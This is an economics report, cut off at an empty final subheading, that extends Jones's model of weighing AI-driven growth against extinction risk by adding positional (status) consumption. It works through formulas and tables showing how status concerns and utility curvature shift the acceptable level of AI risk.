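# Discounting status gains when weighing faster AI growth against catastrophic risk

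## Why gains that cancel out matter for the pace of AI

Economists who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to ask how much risk of catastrophe people should accept in return for faster economic growth. AI that automates research and much other work might raise living standards more quickly than any earlier technology. Many AI researchers think such systems could also escape human control and, in the worst case, kill everyone. Slowing down would mean giving up some of the growth, at least for a while, but would leave more time to make the systems safe.

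The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests slowing the pace by capping the existential risk that each leading company may run, for example at 1% a month. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has argued that slowing down could allow another year or two for safety research and testing. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled the benefits and drawbacks of such rules. At full speed, the chance of an irreversible loss of human control in Gan's scenario is 75%, a figure based on the AI Futures Project's judgement rather than measurement. If a lab instead puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development, the chance falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would otherwise have had over five years. These results assume the lowest research productivity at which the plan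 can meet both its safety limit and its deadline. Gan reports the risk and the lost services without converting one into the other.

Choosing a pace for AI requires weighing extra consumption against the risk of death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) does this by measuring the value of a year of life in years of average consumption. Economists put the value of a statistical life in the United States at around $10 million. This figure applies to small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Someone aged 40 has perhaps 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth a little over 6 years of consumption, which Jones rounds to 6. At that rate, a 1% chance of losing a year of life is as bad as losing 6% of a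 year's consumption, and growth has to deliver more than that to be worth the risk.

On the growth side of this comparison, a person's well-being in Jones's model depends only on their own consumption. A doubling of income is therefore worth the same to someone whose income alone doubles as to someone whose whole country's income doubles. Most people's experience of pay rises suggests that a rise is worth more when others don't get one too.

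### One raise, or a raise for everyone

Suppose eleven people in an office each earn $40,000 a year and spend all of it. If their employer gives one of them a 10% raise, she can buy $4,000 more each year, and she also earns more than her ten colleagues. If the employer instead gives all eleven the same raise, she can still buy $4,000 more, but nobody would earn more than anyone else.

If a person gets some of her satisfaction from being ahead of others, a raise for everyone is worth less to her than a raise for her alone. The difference depends on the positional share, α, which is the fraction of the benefit from one more dollar of her own consumption that comes from higher relative consumption. Relative consumption is her consumption compared with reference consumption, the average consumption of the people she measures herself against. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in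 *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, formally define this share as the "degree of positionality". They divide the well-being that an extra dollar adds through relative consumption by the total it adds, both directly and through relative consumption. A share of 0 means that comparison does not matter, and a share of 1 means that only comparison matters.

Let the share be 0.4. Economists write relative consumption in two ways, and the example can be worked in both. In the difference form, well-being is own consumption minus a share of reference consumption:

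u = c − αR

where c is what she spends and R is what her colleagues spend on average. Before any raise, u is 40,000 − 0.4 × 40,000 = 24,000. The solo raise takes it to 44,000 − 16,000 = 28,000, a gain of 4,000. The general raise takes it to 44,000 − 17,600 = 26,400, a gain of 2,400, which is 60% of the solo gain. In the ratio form, well-being depends on own consumption divided by that of others:

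u = c^(1−α) × (c/R)^α

Here the solo raise lifts u by 10% and the general raise lifts it by 5.9%. So the answer is about 60% either way.

The two forms agree because everyone started at the same level. Suppose instead that someone on $20,000 has colleagues on $40,000. A general 10% raise gives her $2,000 more to spend but increases reference consumption by $4,000. Under the difference form, her net gain is worth only $400. Under the ratio form, she still gets about 60% of the benefit she would have had if only she had received the raise.

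The private value of extra consumption is what it is worth to one person when no one else's consumption changes, which is $4,000 in the office example. Its social value is what it is worth per person when everyone gets it, which is $2,400. The $1,600 difference equals the total loss to colleagues when only one person gets the raise. If that person spends $4,000 more, average spending in each of the ten colleagues' reference groups rises by $400, because each group has ten members. With a share of 0.4, each colleague loses the equivalent of $160, and the ten together lose $1,600.

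Layard's *Happiness and Public Policy* treats this loss as an externality, a cost that one person's decision imposes on others, like a factory's smoke. In his model, people work too hard because they count the private value of extra income and ignore its effect on everyone else. The income tax rate that would correct this is exactly equal to the positional share. One can accept this accounting without supporting the tax. *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility* (Clark, Frijters and Shields, 2008) similarly describes status as a zero-sum game, in which raising everyone's income by the same proportion leaves each person's status unchanged.

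Growth in Jones's model raises everyone's income together, and a slower pace holds everyone back together. A worker who turns down a promotion falls behind her colleagues, and she is right to count that as a loss. But when a country takes two more years to reach a given income, none of its people fall behind one another as a result, although those who compare themselves with a faster-growing country abroad might still feel the difference. Robert Frank's *Are Positional Externalities Different?* describes contests in which every candidate spends more, nobody's chance of winning changes, and all of them may prefer an agreement to hold back. If part of the appeal of fast growth comes from gains in relative position that cancel out in this way, then restraint sacrifices less than it seems to each person thinking about her own income.

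### Diminishing benefit, habituation and comparison

Growth can please people less than they expected for reasons unrelated to how they compare with their colleagues. Analysts have to separate these reasons from the effects of status, or they will subtract the same disappointment twice.

An extra $4,000 does more for someone living on $20,000 than for someone living on $400,000. Economists use a number called curvature, γ, to describe how fast the benefit shrinks as consumption rises. At γ = 1, known as logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being; at higher values, each doubling adds less than the one before. Models that weigh growth against extinction already include curvature, and their results depend heavily on it. With growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the total risk that Jones finds worth taking drops from about one in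 three to 4% when curvature rises from 1 to 2. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows a similarly sharp fall in the tolerable risk once curvature exceeds 1. A correction for comparison is an additional adjustment, whatever curvature one has chosen.

People also get used to what they have. Layard models this habituation with nearly the same formula as comparison, but subtracts a share of the person's own income last year instead of a share of other people's current income. He reports that in the US General Social Survey, a long-running national questionnaire, the change in a person's income affects happiness more than its level does, which would be a large effect. But the worker gets used to $44,000 whether or not her colleagues earn it too. Habituation reduces the private and social value of a raise together, so it creates no gap between them.

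Continued growth does not cancel out gains through habituation the way it does through comparison with other people. Someone whose income rises by 10% every year always earns 10% more than she did the year before, and faster growth widens that gap. Everyone can stay ahead of their own past income for as long as growth lasts, but they cannot all get ahead of one another.

Only comparison, then, makes people's gains offset one another, so that a raise for everyone is worth less to each person than a raise they alone receive. A trend in national happiness can't by itself show what share of the gains is positional, because flat happiness during decades of growth might come from comparison, habituation, sharply diminishing benefits, or a side effect of growth such as pollution or congestion, which Easterlin (1974) mentioned as a rival explanation of his own findings.

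### Where the idea comes from

Adam Smith noticed, as Alpizar and colleagues recall, that a woman needed better clothes to appear in public without shame in England than in Scotland. In 1899 Thorstein Veblen gave the name "conspicuous consumption" to spending that signals a person's place in society. In 1949 James Duesenberry brought comparison into the theory of saving and spending, with a formula in which the benefit of a person's spending depends on its ratio to other people's spending. Easterlin applied that formula to surveys of happiness. Richer people within a country said they were happier, but richer countries were not clearly happier than poorer ones, and Americans were no happier in 1970 than in the late 1940s. Social scientists, as Frank notes in *The Easterlin Paradox Revisited*, have struggled for decades to explain this pattern, and some dispute it. Easterlin borrowed Karl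 Marx's image of a small house that contents its owner until a palace goes up beside it. He argued that it is a fallacy of composition to assume that, because more income makes any one person happier, more income for everyone makes everyone happier. Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in 1976, and Frank gave it its usual meaning in economics in the 1980s.

Hirsch and Frank used the term "positional good" differently. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's positional goods as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly so, such as old master paintings, land by the sea and jobs at the top of an organisation. These go to the richest or best qualified people, so when everyone's income rises, the same people get the same seafront land at a higher price. Frank's positional goods are goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of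 their kind, such as houses and suits. Frank's class is wider than Veblen's, because comparison can matter even when nobody is showing off. Tyssedal's example is a pair of headphones that sounds worse after the listener has tried a better pair.

The positional share defined above follows Frank, since it concerns how people compare themselves with others. But Hirsch's mechanism would also make a general raise worth less than a solo one, even among people who feel no envy. A worker who gets a raise alone can outbid others for the house near the beach, but not if all her rivals get the same raise. A share estimated only from how people feel about being ahead or behind would omit this effect, and so might understate how much of a private gain cancels out. The size of the omission depends on what people would spend the extra income on and whether AI can increase the supply of those things.

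The choice of pace depends partly on how large the positional share of growth is and on how excluding it changes the acceptable risk, meaning the largest one-time probability of extinction at which adopting AI still raises expected welfare. The positional share is 0 in standard economic theory and close to 1 on the strongest reading of Easterlin's evidence. The 0.4 in the office example is near the average that Alpizar and colleagues found among students in Costa Rica. A short search found no model of AI growth and extinction that includes relative consumption, and Gan's review of related work, which covers protective research, racing rivals and adoption under uncertainty, describes none. The calculations below that combine the two literatures are therefore original. A share of 0.4 need not lower the acceptable risk by 40%, because the effect also depends on curvature, the value of a year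 of life and how fast the economy would have grown without AI.

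## Jones's model with and without a positional share

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, circulated his analysis of AI growth and extinction as a working paper in 2023, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it as *The AI Dilemma* in 2024. In the simpler of his two models, AI is a machine that society can switch on and later switch off for good. Consumption grows fast while the machine runs, but each year brings some chance that it kills everyone, so society has to decide how long to leave it on. A positional share changes only the value of the growth in this decision, so its effect is fairly easy to trace.

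### When to switch the AI off

Let c₀ be consumption per person today, g the growth rate that AI delivers, δ the annual risk of extinction and T the number of years the AI runs. Then

consumption: c = c₀ × e^(gT)

chance of survival: S = e^(−δT)

If consumption grows 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year, ten years of AI multiply consumption by 2.7 and leave a 90% chance that humanity survives.

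Jones simplifies further by letting all the growth and risk arrive at once. Society picks T, faces the risk and, if it survives, consumes c every year from then on. Expected welfare is the chance of survival times u(c), the well-being people get from consuming c, with death counted as zero. Population size and the discounting of future years only multiply expected welfare by a constant, so they don't affect the choice of T.

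Suppose the AI has already run for a while and society is considering one more year. The cost is a probability δ of losing u(c). The benefit is that consumption rises by a fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the well-being from one more dollar. Dividing both by c × u′(c) converts well-being into years of consumption. The cost becomes δ × v(c) and the benefit becomes g, so society should run the AI until

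v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

In Jones's model, v is the value of a year of life and g/δ is the ratio of AI's benefit to its risk. Today v is about 6 in the United States, below the ratio of 10 in Jones's main example, so it makes sense to start using the AI. As people get richer, an extra dollar does less for them and they have more to lose by dying, so v rises until it reaches 10, when society should switch the AI off.

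The rule can also be shown in dollars, using the same 40-year-old American with $40,000 a year to consume and 40 years left. If the AI runs for one year, her consumption rises by about 10%, or $4,000, in each of those 40 years, for a total gain of $160,000. Each remaining year is worth six times her annual consumption, or $240,000, so all 40 are worth $9.6 million, and a 1% chance of losing them costs her $96,000. Jones (2025) uses a similar figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, valuing the avoidance of a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. The ratio of her gain to her cost is 10 to 6. Discounting her later years would shrink both sums by the same proportion.

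How long the AI should run depends on how quickly v rises from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, v rises by 1 each time consumption multiplies by 2.7, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. By comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At 10% annual growth, the AI runs for 40 years and the total risk of extinction is 33%. With a curvature of 2, v reaches 10 after consumption has risen by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. With a curvature of 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years and the risk is 2%. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) asks whether entrepreneurs are not very averse to risk. If so, the people building AI would be closer to the 40-year answer than the 4.5-year one.

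If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the benefit-to-risk ratio falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start, whatever the curvature. In the dollar example, the risk now costs $192,000, while the gain is still $160,000.

The 33% is the risk at the best stopping point. People in the model would accept a higher risk if their only alternative were no AI growth. With logarithmic utility, even a run of about 95 years, with a 61% risk of extinction, would leave expected welfare slightly higher than never starting. (The 61% is this report's own calculation from Jones's formula.) These numbers are a reason to distrust logarithmic utility over very large changes in consumption, but the log case is algebraically simple and shows the effect of a positional share clearly.

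### Removing the gains that cancel out

The value of 6 comes from people's individual choices. Someone who takes a safer job at lower pay has less to spend while her neighbours' spending stays the same, so she gives up both what the money would have bought and some relative consumption. When economists infer from such choices that a year of life is worth $240,000 to her, they are measuring it in dollars at their private value. AI growth makes everyone richer together, so each extra dollar has only its social value. Comparing the value of life with the gains from growth requires putting both in the same units.

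Johansson-Stenman and Sterner (2013) derive the conversion factor in *Discounting and Relative Consumption*, a study of how to weigh far-future costs and benefits, such as those of climate change. As in the office example, a dollar for everybody is worth 1 − α times as much to each person as a dollar that only she receives. Everyone in Jones's simple model consumes the same amount, so the ratio and difference forms give the same factor.

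In the dollar example, a positional share of 0.2 reduces the social value of the first year of AI growth from $160,000 to $128,000. The risk still costs $96,000, because nobody's relative position softens the loss when everyone dies. At a share of 0.4 the growth is worth $96,000 and society is indifferent about starting. In general, starting is worthwhile only if

v/(1 − α) < g/δ

and solving for the share at which the two sides are equal gives the threshold

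α* = 1 − vδ/g

With v = 6, δ = 1% and g = 10%, the threshold is 0.4. Curvature doesn't appear in the formula. Jones sets v to 6 at today's consumption for every value of curvature, so curvature affects only how fast v rises once the AI is running. (The office example above also used a share of 0.4, but that match is a coincidence of round numbers.)

Below the threshold, the share shortens the run. In the ratio form with logarithmic utility, growth of gT in everyone's consumption raises v by (1 − α)gT, since the rest of the gain cancels out. Society should stop when v reaches (1 − α) times the benefit-to-risk ratio:

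v + (1 − α)gT = (1 − α)g/δ

which rearranges to

T = 1/δ − v/((1 − α)g)

where v is the value today. With Jones's numbers this is 100 − 60/(1 − α) years. The difference form leads to the same expression in the log case. The first row of the table below reproduces Jones's results, with another decimal place where he rounds to whole percentages, and the other rows are original calculations in the ratio form.

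| Positional share (α) | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 years, 33% risk | 4.5 years, 4.4% | 2.4 years, 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 33 years, 28% | 4.0 years, 3.9% | 2.1 years, 2.1% |
| 0.2 | 25 years, 22% | 3.1 years, 3.1% | 1.7 years, 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 14 years, 13% | 1.9 years, 1.9% | 1.0 years, 1.0% |
| 0.4 | no start | no start | no start |

In the log column, a positional share of 0.2 reduces the value of growth by a fifth, the running time by three-eighths and the total risk by a third. The last two fall by more than a fifth because the loss from the risk stays the same. Growth is initially worth 10 and the loss from the risk is 6, leaving a margin of 4. Cutting the value of growth to 8 halves that margin, and cutting it to 6 removes it. Final consumption shrinks even faster, from a 55-fold rise with no positional share to a 12-fold rise at 0.2 and a 4-fold rise at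 0.3.

The highest risk that people would tolerate rather than forgo all AI growth falls similarly as the positional share rises. In the log case, it is 61% with no positional share, 42% at a share of 0.2, 26% at 0.3 and zero at 0.4.

With more curvature, the two forms of the comparison begin to give different run lengths. At γ = 2, the difference form gives runs of 2.6 years at a share of 0.2 and 1.4 years at 0.3, compared with 3.1 and 1.9 years in the table. Both forms give the same threshold of 0.4 because they assign the same value to the first year of growth.

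The table also holds the share constant as people get richer, which may be wrong. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner describe the evidence as inconclusive but read it as suggesting that relative consumption matters more at higher incomes. If so, the decision to start would not change, since it depends on the share today. But more of the gains would cancel out in later years, so society should stop sooner than the table indicates.

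### How much of the value of life is private

Dividing v by 1 − α assumes that the figure of 6 is entirely a private value. Frank and Sunstein (2001) made essentially this argument about workplace safety in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position*. They imagine two workers who can each take a safe job at $300 a week or a risky one at $350. Each values safety at $100 a week. Earning more than the other worker feels as good as another $100, and earning less feels as bad as losing $100.

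If one worker takes the safe job, the other does better with the risky job, which gives him $450 ($350 in pay plus $100 for being ahead), against $400 for the safe job. If one takes the risky job, the other again does better with the risky job, which gives him $350, against $300 for the safe job ($300 in pay plus $100 for safety, minus $100 for falling behind). So both take the risky job and each ends up with the equivalent of $350, although both would have had $400 if they had both taken the safe job. An economist watching them would conclude that safety is worth less than $50 a week to each, when it is actually worth $100.

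Frank and Sunstein then estimate how much real value-of-life figures need to rise, using Dutch survey data that imply a positional share of about one-third. They reckon that a worker who would pay $1,000 for some extra safety if no one else paid would pay $333 more if everyone did. This raises a $5 million value of life to $6.7 million. On their own assumptions, the adjustment is slightly too small. If everyone also pays the additional $333, that payment doesn't lower the worker's relative position either, so he would pay a further $111, then $37, and so on. These additions total $500, the same increase as dividing $1,000 by 1 − α. The corrected value of life would be $7.5 million, and Jones's 6 would become 9, still below the benefit-to-risk ratio of 10.

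Frank and Sunstein also try to infer the share from pay. Among estate agents, who spend little time together, a worker who brings in an extra dollar earns about 70 cents more. Among research chemists, who work closely with one another, the figure is less than 9 cents. Frank and Sunstein attribute most of the gap to rank, reasoning that the best chemists accept lower pay in return for being at the top of their group, while weaker ones receive extra pay for being at the bottom. They conclude that a chemist would be roughly indifferent between a $10,000 raise for the whole group and a $4,000 raise for himself alone, which implies a share of 0.6, well above the threshold. But employers also compress pay for other reasons, including the difficulty of assigning credit for a joint discovery, and Frank and Sunstein call their estimate back-of-the-envelope, so it is weak evidence for any particular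 share.

A more important complication is that people seldom buy safety entirely alone. Workers in the same firm usually face similar dangers. Someone who joins a safer, lower-paying firm falls behind her friends and neighbours but not behind her new colleagues, who have made the same trade. The value of safety that economists estimate from wages is therefore already partly a social value. Frank and Sunstein give the example of a worker whose reference group is half colleagues and half other people, so they halve their correction.

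The same assumption weakens the correction to Jones's model. If half of a person's reference group makes the same sacrifice for safety, she loses only half as much relative consumption, so the right multiplier for v is (1 − α/2)/(1 − α). The threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.57. At a positional share of 0.4, v rises from 6 to 8 instead of 10, and with logarithmic utility the AI should run for 20 years, at a total risk of 18%. If the whole reference group makes the same trade, the multiplier is 1 and Jones's original answer is unchanged. These figures are again this report's own calculations, and the one-half proportion is an illustration that nobody has measured.

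The same issue arises with surveys. *State-Variable Public Goods and Social Comparisons over Time* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2013) studies shared goods that build up or wear away over time, with the climate as its main example. When researchers ask people what they would pay without mentioning that others will have to pay too, concern for relative consumption is usually a reason to provide more of the good than the answers suggest. When the question works like a referendum, in which everyone pays if the proposal passes, the answers already leave out the loss of relative position. Whether Jones's 6 needs correcting therefore depends on its source. US agencies were relying mainly on wage studies when Frank and Sunstein wrote, and those studies capture individual choices, with the qualification about colleagues. A value of life from a referendum-style survey would need no correction.

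Some economists reject the correction outright. Kniesner and Viscusi (2002), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argue that there is no reason to think relative position matters to people's decisions about safety or to the government's estimates. Viscusi and Kniesner (2005), in *Value of a Statistical Life*, tested the idea on American wage data by adding each worker's rank in their state's wage distribution to a standard equation that explains wages by job risk and other factors. The estimated value of life fell by 25–33%, whereas Frank and Sunstein's argument had led them to expect a rise.

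This result is hard to interpret because a worker's rank in the wage distribution depends on her wage. If a dangerous job pays more, it also raises her rank, so the rank variable is likely to capture some of the extra pay for danger, which alone could lower the estimate. The equation also doesn't measure what people would pay for safety if everyone paid together, which is the quantity in dispute. The test is better evidence that the private value of life is uncertain than that the private and social values are equal. Taken at face value, the result would lower Jones's v to between 4 and 4.5 and raise the threshold to between 0.55 and 0.6.

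*Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, a reply to Frank and Sunstein, makes a criticism that seems stronger. The direction of the correction depends on what people compare. If people also care about being safer than others, part of the private value of safety is positional too. Suppose that part is a fifth. Then the part of v that remains when everyone becomes safer is 4.8, and the threshold becomes 0.52. If the positional shares of safety and consumption are equal, the two distortions cancel out and no correction is needed.

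Some evidence on this point favours Frank and Sunstein. *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* (2007) reports a choice experiment with a random sample of Swedes, who on average treated income and cars as highly positional but car safety as much less so. People can see a neighbour's car but usually not how well it would protect him in a crash.

*Three Questions* also notes that Frank and Sunstein's chemist should be willing to give up $6,000 of a $10,000 raise to stop his colleagues from getting the same raise. Few people would admit to that, and some would pay to raise their colleagues' wages. The reply cites direct evidence that only a minority behave as Frank and Sunstein assume. A society's positional share is an average over all its members, including those who are pleased when others do well and whose share is therefore negative. This is a reason to expect a modest average, but it doesn't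 change the formula.

The correction probably goes in the direction Frank and Sunstein describe. Its full size, v/(1 − α), looks like an upper limit, because some people make the sacrifice together with the colleagues they compare themselves to, and because safety may itself be slightly positional.

### How far the threshold moves

The threshold of 0.4 depends as much on the annual risk as on anything to do with status. Jones says that his risk values of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an interview published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), he cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. The table below shows this report's own calculations of the threshold for other combinations of risk and growth, with v kept at 6.

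| Growth with AI | Annual risk 0.5% | Annual risk 1% | Annual risk 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.40 | no start at any share | no start at any share |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.40 | no start at any share |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Halving the annual risk from 1% to 0.5% raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.7, so a share of 0.4 no longer rules out starting. With logarithmic utility, that share allows a run of 100 years at a total risk of 39%, compared with 140 years and 50% without a positional share. If the annual risk is 2%, a positional share makes no difference to the decision, because starting is not justified even without one. The share changes the decision only within a range of annual risks, which is 1% to 1.67% if the share is 0.4 and growth is 10%.

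The result is safer to express as a change in the highest annual risk at which starting is worthwhile, which is (1 − α)g/v, where α is the positional share, g the growth rate and v the value of life. With growth of 10%, this maximum is 1.67% with no positional share, 1.33% at a share of 0.2 and 1% at 0.4. A share of 0.4 lowers the maximum by 40% whatever the values of g and v. Someone who doesn't know whether AI's annual risk is 0.1% or 5% can still accept that proportion, but it doesn't show whether the actual risk is above or below the maximum.

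Supporters of faster development might respond that Jones's value of life is too high. Poorer people place a lower value on a year of life relative to what they consume, because extra consumption benefits them more. For someone on half of average US consumption, Jones's formula gives a v of 5.3 with logarithmic utility and 2.5 with a curvature of 2, so the thresholds become 0.47 and 0.75. Jones expects people in poor countries to be more willing than Americans to accept the risks of AI, and a positional share doesn't reverse that.

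A lower v restores the case for starting in many of these examples. At v = 4 the threshold is 0.6, and with a share of 0.4 and logarithmic utility the AI should run for 33 years at a 28% risk. But leaving out the positional share would still cause an error of the same proportion as before, since the highest annual risk worth taking would be 1.5% with the share and 2.5% without it.

There are also reasons to choose a higher v. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, which he says could justify more caution. If this view raised the effective v to 8, the threshold would drop to 0.2, and at 10 there would be no margin left for a positional share to remove.

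Faster growth also raises the threshold. If AI delivered 30% growth a year at a 1% risk, it would be worth starting for any positional share below 0.8. This assumes that growth can increase without a matching increase in risk, which Jones doubts. He thinks an AI able to transform living standards is the kind most likely to endanger everyone. The table shows that the threshold stays at 0.4 if growth and risk both double, from 10% and 1% to 20% and 2%.

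The relevant growth rate is also lower than it first appears, because the economy would grow without AI. Jones's simple model assumes no growth once the AI is switched off. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, replaces this with growth of 2% a year. In a case with almost logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, the planner no longer wants to start it.

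Ordinary growth narrows the margin in two ways. Running the AI adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and extinction destroys a future that would have kept improving anyway. With logarithmic utility, and g₀ standing for growth without AI and ρ for the rate at which society discounts future well-being, the condition to start becomes

δ × (v/(1 − α) + g₀/ρ) < g − g₀

If AI brings 10% growth at a 1% annual risk, adding ordinary growth of 2% lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2, using a 4% discount rate and Jones's other baseline numbers. With a 2% discount rate, the threshold is 0.14. So a fairly small positional share is enough to reverse the decision once the economy can grow without AI. If AI brings 30% growth at the same risk, ordinary growth hardly matters, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.78 with a 4% discount rate.

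## When the correction shrinks or reverses

The decision to start the AI depends on its first year of growth, when people are barely richer than today and an extra dollar is worth about as much to them as it is now. A positional share of 0.4 then cuts the value of growth by 40%, whatever the curvature. Curvature starts to matter after several decades of growth, when people are far richer. In some versions of the model it reverses the correction, so that a society whose members care about status should accept a higher risk of extinction than one whose members don't.

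Jones's second model shows this. Adopting AI raises growth permanently from 2% a year to 10%, and society faces the whole risk at once, on the day of adoption. If humanity survives that day, the danger is over. (Jones also lets AI lengthen people's lives, but the version used here leaves lifespans alone.)

A year of life today is worth 6 years of consumption, and growth makes later years worth more. The model discounts future years at 2% a year, partly for impatience and partly because people die of ordinary causes. With logarithmic utility, the average year over the whole future, discounted at that rate, is worth 7 without AI and 11 with it. Adopting AI is worthwhile if 11 times the chance of survival is more than 7, so the acceptable risk is 4/11, or 36%. (Jones reports 35% because he uses a curvature of 1.01.) With a curvature of 2, the averages are 6.5 and 6.83, and the acceptable risk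 falls to 4.9%. With a curvature of 3, it is 1.9%.

If half of the benefit of extra consumption is positional, growth in the log case adds 0.5 instead of 1 to the average year without AI, and 2.5 instead of 5 with AI. The averages fall to 6.5 and 8.5, and the acceptable risk falls to 24%. The gain from AI is halved, but the acceptable risk drops by only about a third, because the rich future that extinction would destroy is also worth less.

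### One person's curvature and a whole society's

The log case hides the fact that there are two kinds of curvature once people compare themselves with others. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner define both. The individual's curvature is how fast the benefit of an extra dollar shrinks as one person's consumption rises and everyone else's stays the same. It measures how averse she is to gambling with her own income. Society's curvature is how fast that benefit shrinks when everyone's consumption rises together and relative consumption doesn't change. It measures how averse she would be to gambling on behalf of her whole generation.

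The difference form shows why a person's caution about her own income can differ from her caution about everyone's. Suppose an office worker and her colleagues each spend $40,000, and the positional share is 0.5. Subtracting half of her colleagues' average spending from her own leaves $20,000. If she alone loses $4,000, that figure falls to $16,000, a drop of 20%. If everyone loses $4,000, it falls to $18,000, a drop of 10%. Comparison doubles the stakes when only her income is at risk, so she is more cautious with it than she would be with everyone's.

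Johansson-Stenman and Sterner derive the relation between the two curvatures for both forms:

difference form: society's curvature = (1 − α) × individual's curvature

ratio form: society's curvature = α + (1 − α) × individual's curvature

In their example, the positional share is 0.5 and individual curvature is 2. Society's curvature is then 1 in the difference form, which means logarithmic utility, and 1.5 in the ratio form.

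They worked this out to find the right discount rate for climate policy. If society's curvature is low, an extra dollar still helps rich descendants a lot, so governments should discount the future less. In one example they discuss, impatience is 2% a year, growth is 2% and the individual's curvature is 2, which gives a discount rate of 6%. Replacing that 2 with society's curvature of 1 lowers the rate to 4% and strengthens the case for protecting the climate. In the AI problem, however, the rich descendants receive the growth, so valuing their consumption more highly is a reason to accept more risk for that growth.

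The acceptable risk in Jones's model depends on the positional share and on society's curvature, written here as η. With r for the 2% discount rate and v for today's value of a year of life, the average year in a future with growth g is worth

w(g) = v + (1 − α) × g / (r + (η − 1) × g)

and the acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − w(2%) / w(10%)

The first column of percentages in the table comes from Jones's model with no positional share. The other columns are original calculations, which keep v at 6 and treat all of it as a private value.

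| Assumption about curvature | Society's curvature at α = 0.5 | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility, ratio form | 1 | 36% | 32% | 27% | 24% |
| Ratio form, individual's curvature 2 | 1.5 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| Difference form, society's curvature 2 | 2 | 4.9% | 4.0% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Difference form, individual's curvature 2 | 1 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 13.3% | 23.5% |

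A larger positional share makes each general gain in consumption worth less, which lowers the acceptable risk. If the individual's curvature stays at 2, a larger share also lowers society's curvature. Gains then keep their value for longer as people get rich, which raises the acceptable risk. If society's curvature stays at 2 instead, a larger share only reduces the value of gains, and a share of 0.5 almost halves the acceptable risk.

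The second force can win because a positional share also reduces the gains from growth without AI, which can leave more for AI to add. With a curvature of 2, no amount of consumption can raise the value of a year of life above 7, so growth can never add more than 1 to today's 6. Ordinary growth of 2% a year adds 0.63 after 50 years, leaving AI to add about 0.36. In the ratio form, a positional share of 0.5 has the same effect on welfare as halving both growth rates. Ordinary growth then adds only 0.39 after 50 years, and AI can add 0.52. In the early decades, AI adds less with a positional share than without one. In year 10, for example, it adds 0.30 rather than 0.45. After about 28 years it adds more with a positional share, and at Jones's discount rate these later years slightly outweigh the earlier ones.

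The second force therefore depends on a long horizon, and in the ratio form the two forces nearly cancel. The acceptable risk peaks at 5.7% when the positional share is near 0.6, and it drops back below 4.9% once the share passes about 0.83. If the individual's curvature is 1.4, the share makes almost no difference: the acceptable risk is 12.4% at a share of 0, 12.4% at 0.2 and 11.9% at 0.4. The correction lowers the acceptable risk when curvature is below 1.4, while a modest share raises the acceptable risk when curvature is higher.

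In the difference form the second force is much stronger, because a share of 0.5 lowers society's curvature from 2 to 1. The acceptable risk is then 23.5%, the same as under log utility with that share. The pattern is similar but milder when curvature starts at 3. If the individual's curvature stays at 3, a share of 0.5 raises Jones's 1.9% to 2.6% in the ratio form and 5.7% in the difference form. If society's curvature stays at 3 instead, the acceptable risk falls to 1.0%.

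The choice between ratio and difference matters here only because it changes society's curvature. If society's curvature is 2, both forms give exactly the same acceptable risks. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner treat the two as points on a scale, with a more general formula:

society's curvature = (1 − α) × individual's curvature + α × ω

where ω describes how hard it is to make up for other people's extra consumption with more of one's own. In the difference form ω is 0, because a given amount of extra spending always makes up for another dollar of theirs, however much they already have. In the ratio form it is 1. If ω is as high as the individual's curvature, the two curvatures are equal and the second force disappears, although people would then have no tendency to spend more when their neighbours do. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner knew of no estimate of ω beyond what keeping up with the neighbours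 implies. This is awkward, since at a share of 0.4 it decides whether the acceptable risk is 3%, 6% or 13%.

This all assumes that the 6 in Jones's calibration is a private value. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman's point about referendum-style surveys therefore matters even more here than it did for the decision to start. If the 6 came from such a survey, it would already be in the same social units as growth, so the first force would be absent and the positional share would act only through society's curvature. With an individual curvature of 2 and a share of 0.5, the acceptable risk in the ratio form would then be 10% instead of 5.7%. If society's curvature were 2 instead, the acceptable risk would stay at 4.9% whatever the share.

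### Which curvature the evidence measures

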